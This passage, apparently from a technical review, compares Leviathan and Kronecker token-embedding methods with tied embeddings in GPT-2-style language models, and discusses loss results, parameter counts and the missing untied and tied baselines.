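| Tied parameters | Training tokens | Tied loss | Leviathan loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 million | 4.2 billion | 3.073 | 3.052 |
| 407 million | 8.4 billion | 2.784 | 2.724 |
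| 1.2 billion | 24.1 billion | 2.489 | 2.402 |

Leviathan had at most 0.84 percent more parameters than the tied baseline and needed at most 0.82 percent more arithmetic per token. Its training steps still took longer, by 26 percent in the smallest model and 9 percent in the largest. The largest model reached the same loss as the baseline in about half the time, while the smallest needed 18 percent more time. After training, one can compute all the input vectors once and store them, which makes the model as fast as a tied one.

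### What separation contributes to Leviathan

Batley and Saha included other designs at the 400-million scale. All of them except the tied baseline have a separate output matrix.

| Input vectors | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 407 million | 2.784 |
| Separate full table | 611 million | 2.801 |
| Product of two smaller matrices | About 409 million | 2.807 |
| Two-layer network | About 409 million | About 2.75 |
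| Network using the three digits | About 409 million | About 2.74 |
| Leviathan | 409 million | 2.724 |

Giving the model separate matrices did not lower the loss. Among the models with a separate output matrix, the loss varied by 0.083 depending on how they produced their input vectors. Leviathan's gain therefore comes from its input function, either alone or combined with a separate output matrix.

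Leviathan may also have an output bias that the tied model lacks. At all three sizes, it has exactly 200,376 more parameters than the tied model's total plus the count given by Batley and Saha's formula for the input function. That is one extra parameter for each token in the vocabulary. A bias can adjust for token frequency, so it may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

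Leviathan's improvement was concentrated in rare tokens. Batley and Saha grouped tokens by how often they occurred in 100 million tokens of training text. In the largest model, Leviathan lowered the loss by 1.65 for tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, and by less than 0.03 for those with 10,000 or more. They attribute the larger improvement for rare tokens to the input function's shared parameters.

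However, the groups appear to be based on the token the model has to predict, and that token's score comes from the output matrix. Better input vectors can help indirectly, for example when a rare name occurs twice in a text. But a separate output matrix or a bias could also help with rare tokens. The same breakdown for the untied model would show how much of the effect comes from the separate matrix or the bias.

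### Kronecker embeddings

*Kronecker Embeddings* builds input vectors from spelling instead. A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and each ordinary English letter takes one byte. The method represents a token as a grid with a row for each byte value and a column for each position. The code κ for "run" is zero everywhere except in three cells: "r" in first place, "u" in second and "n" in third. In general,

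κ = (1/√L) Σ_p (byte at position p) ⊗ (position p)

L is the number of bytes in the token. Each bracket stands for a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and ⊗ combines the two vectors into a grid with a single 1. The method standardises this fixed code and multiplies it by a learned matrix W to get the input vector. In effect, the model learns one vector for each combination of byte and position, and adds up the vectors for the combinations that occur in the token.

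Tokens that share letters in the same places start with similar vectors. Before the learned map W is applied, "run" and "runs" have a cosine of about 0.87, and "nation" and "notion" about 0.83. But GPT-2's tokeniser usually attaches the preceding space to a word, which shifts every letter by one place. The codes for "run" with and without a space therefore have no letter in the same place, so W has to be trained to map these two forms of the same word to similar vectors.

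The main experiment compared Kronecker embeddings with tying in the smallest GPT-2 architecture, using 2.5 billion tokens and three runs of each. The average validation loss was 3.295 with Kronecker embeddings and 3.378 with tying. The gap of 0.083 varied by about 0.007 between runs, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The claimed 91 percent reduction in trainable parameters applies only to the input side. The Kronecker model has 3.1 million parameters in W and 38.6 million in a separate output matrix, while the tied model has a single matrix of 38.6 million. It is therefore about 3.1 million parameters larger than the tied model overall, as the paper acknowledges, and each training step took about 1.2 percent longer. These differences are too small to account for the result.

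The experiment has no untied baseline, which the paper lists as a limitation, so it can't distinguish the effect of spelling from the effect of having a separate output matrix. Luo and colleagues found no gain from untying at a similar size, so a separate matrix alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

The scale of the input vectors may also contribute. With Kronecker embeddings, the standard deviation on the input side stayed near 1 throughout a companion training run, while the tied matrix's rose from 0.020 to 0.026. The paper suggests this stability as a possible cause. A tied model could also have larger input vectors if it multiplied them by a constant, as the original transformer does, so a baseline with that scaling would test whether scale contributes.

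Spelling changes the model's behaviour. After a typing error in the prompt, the Kronecker model kept the same most probable next token in 55.5 percent of 110 cases, compared with 47.3 percent for the tied model. This test used one run of each model.

### Using the computed vectors for both roles

The missing comparison for both designs is a tied version that uses the computed vectors for prediction as well. *Kronecker Embeddings* rules out tying because its codes have 4,096 coordinates while the context vector has 768. That prevents sharing the codes themselves, but after multiplication by W the input vectors also have 768 coordinates. The model could therefore score tokens with

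z_t = (Wᵀ κ_t) · h

Leviathan could use its computed vectors in the same way. The model would be much smaller but might predict poorly, because so few parameters would have to distinguish all the tokens. Adding a learned correction to each token's vector, and using the corrected vector for both input and output, would restore the capacity to distinguish them. If this tied version did as well as the original models, the input function would explain their performance, and if it did worse, the separate output matrix would matter too.
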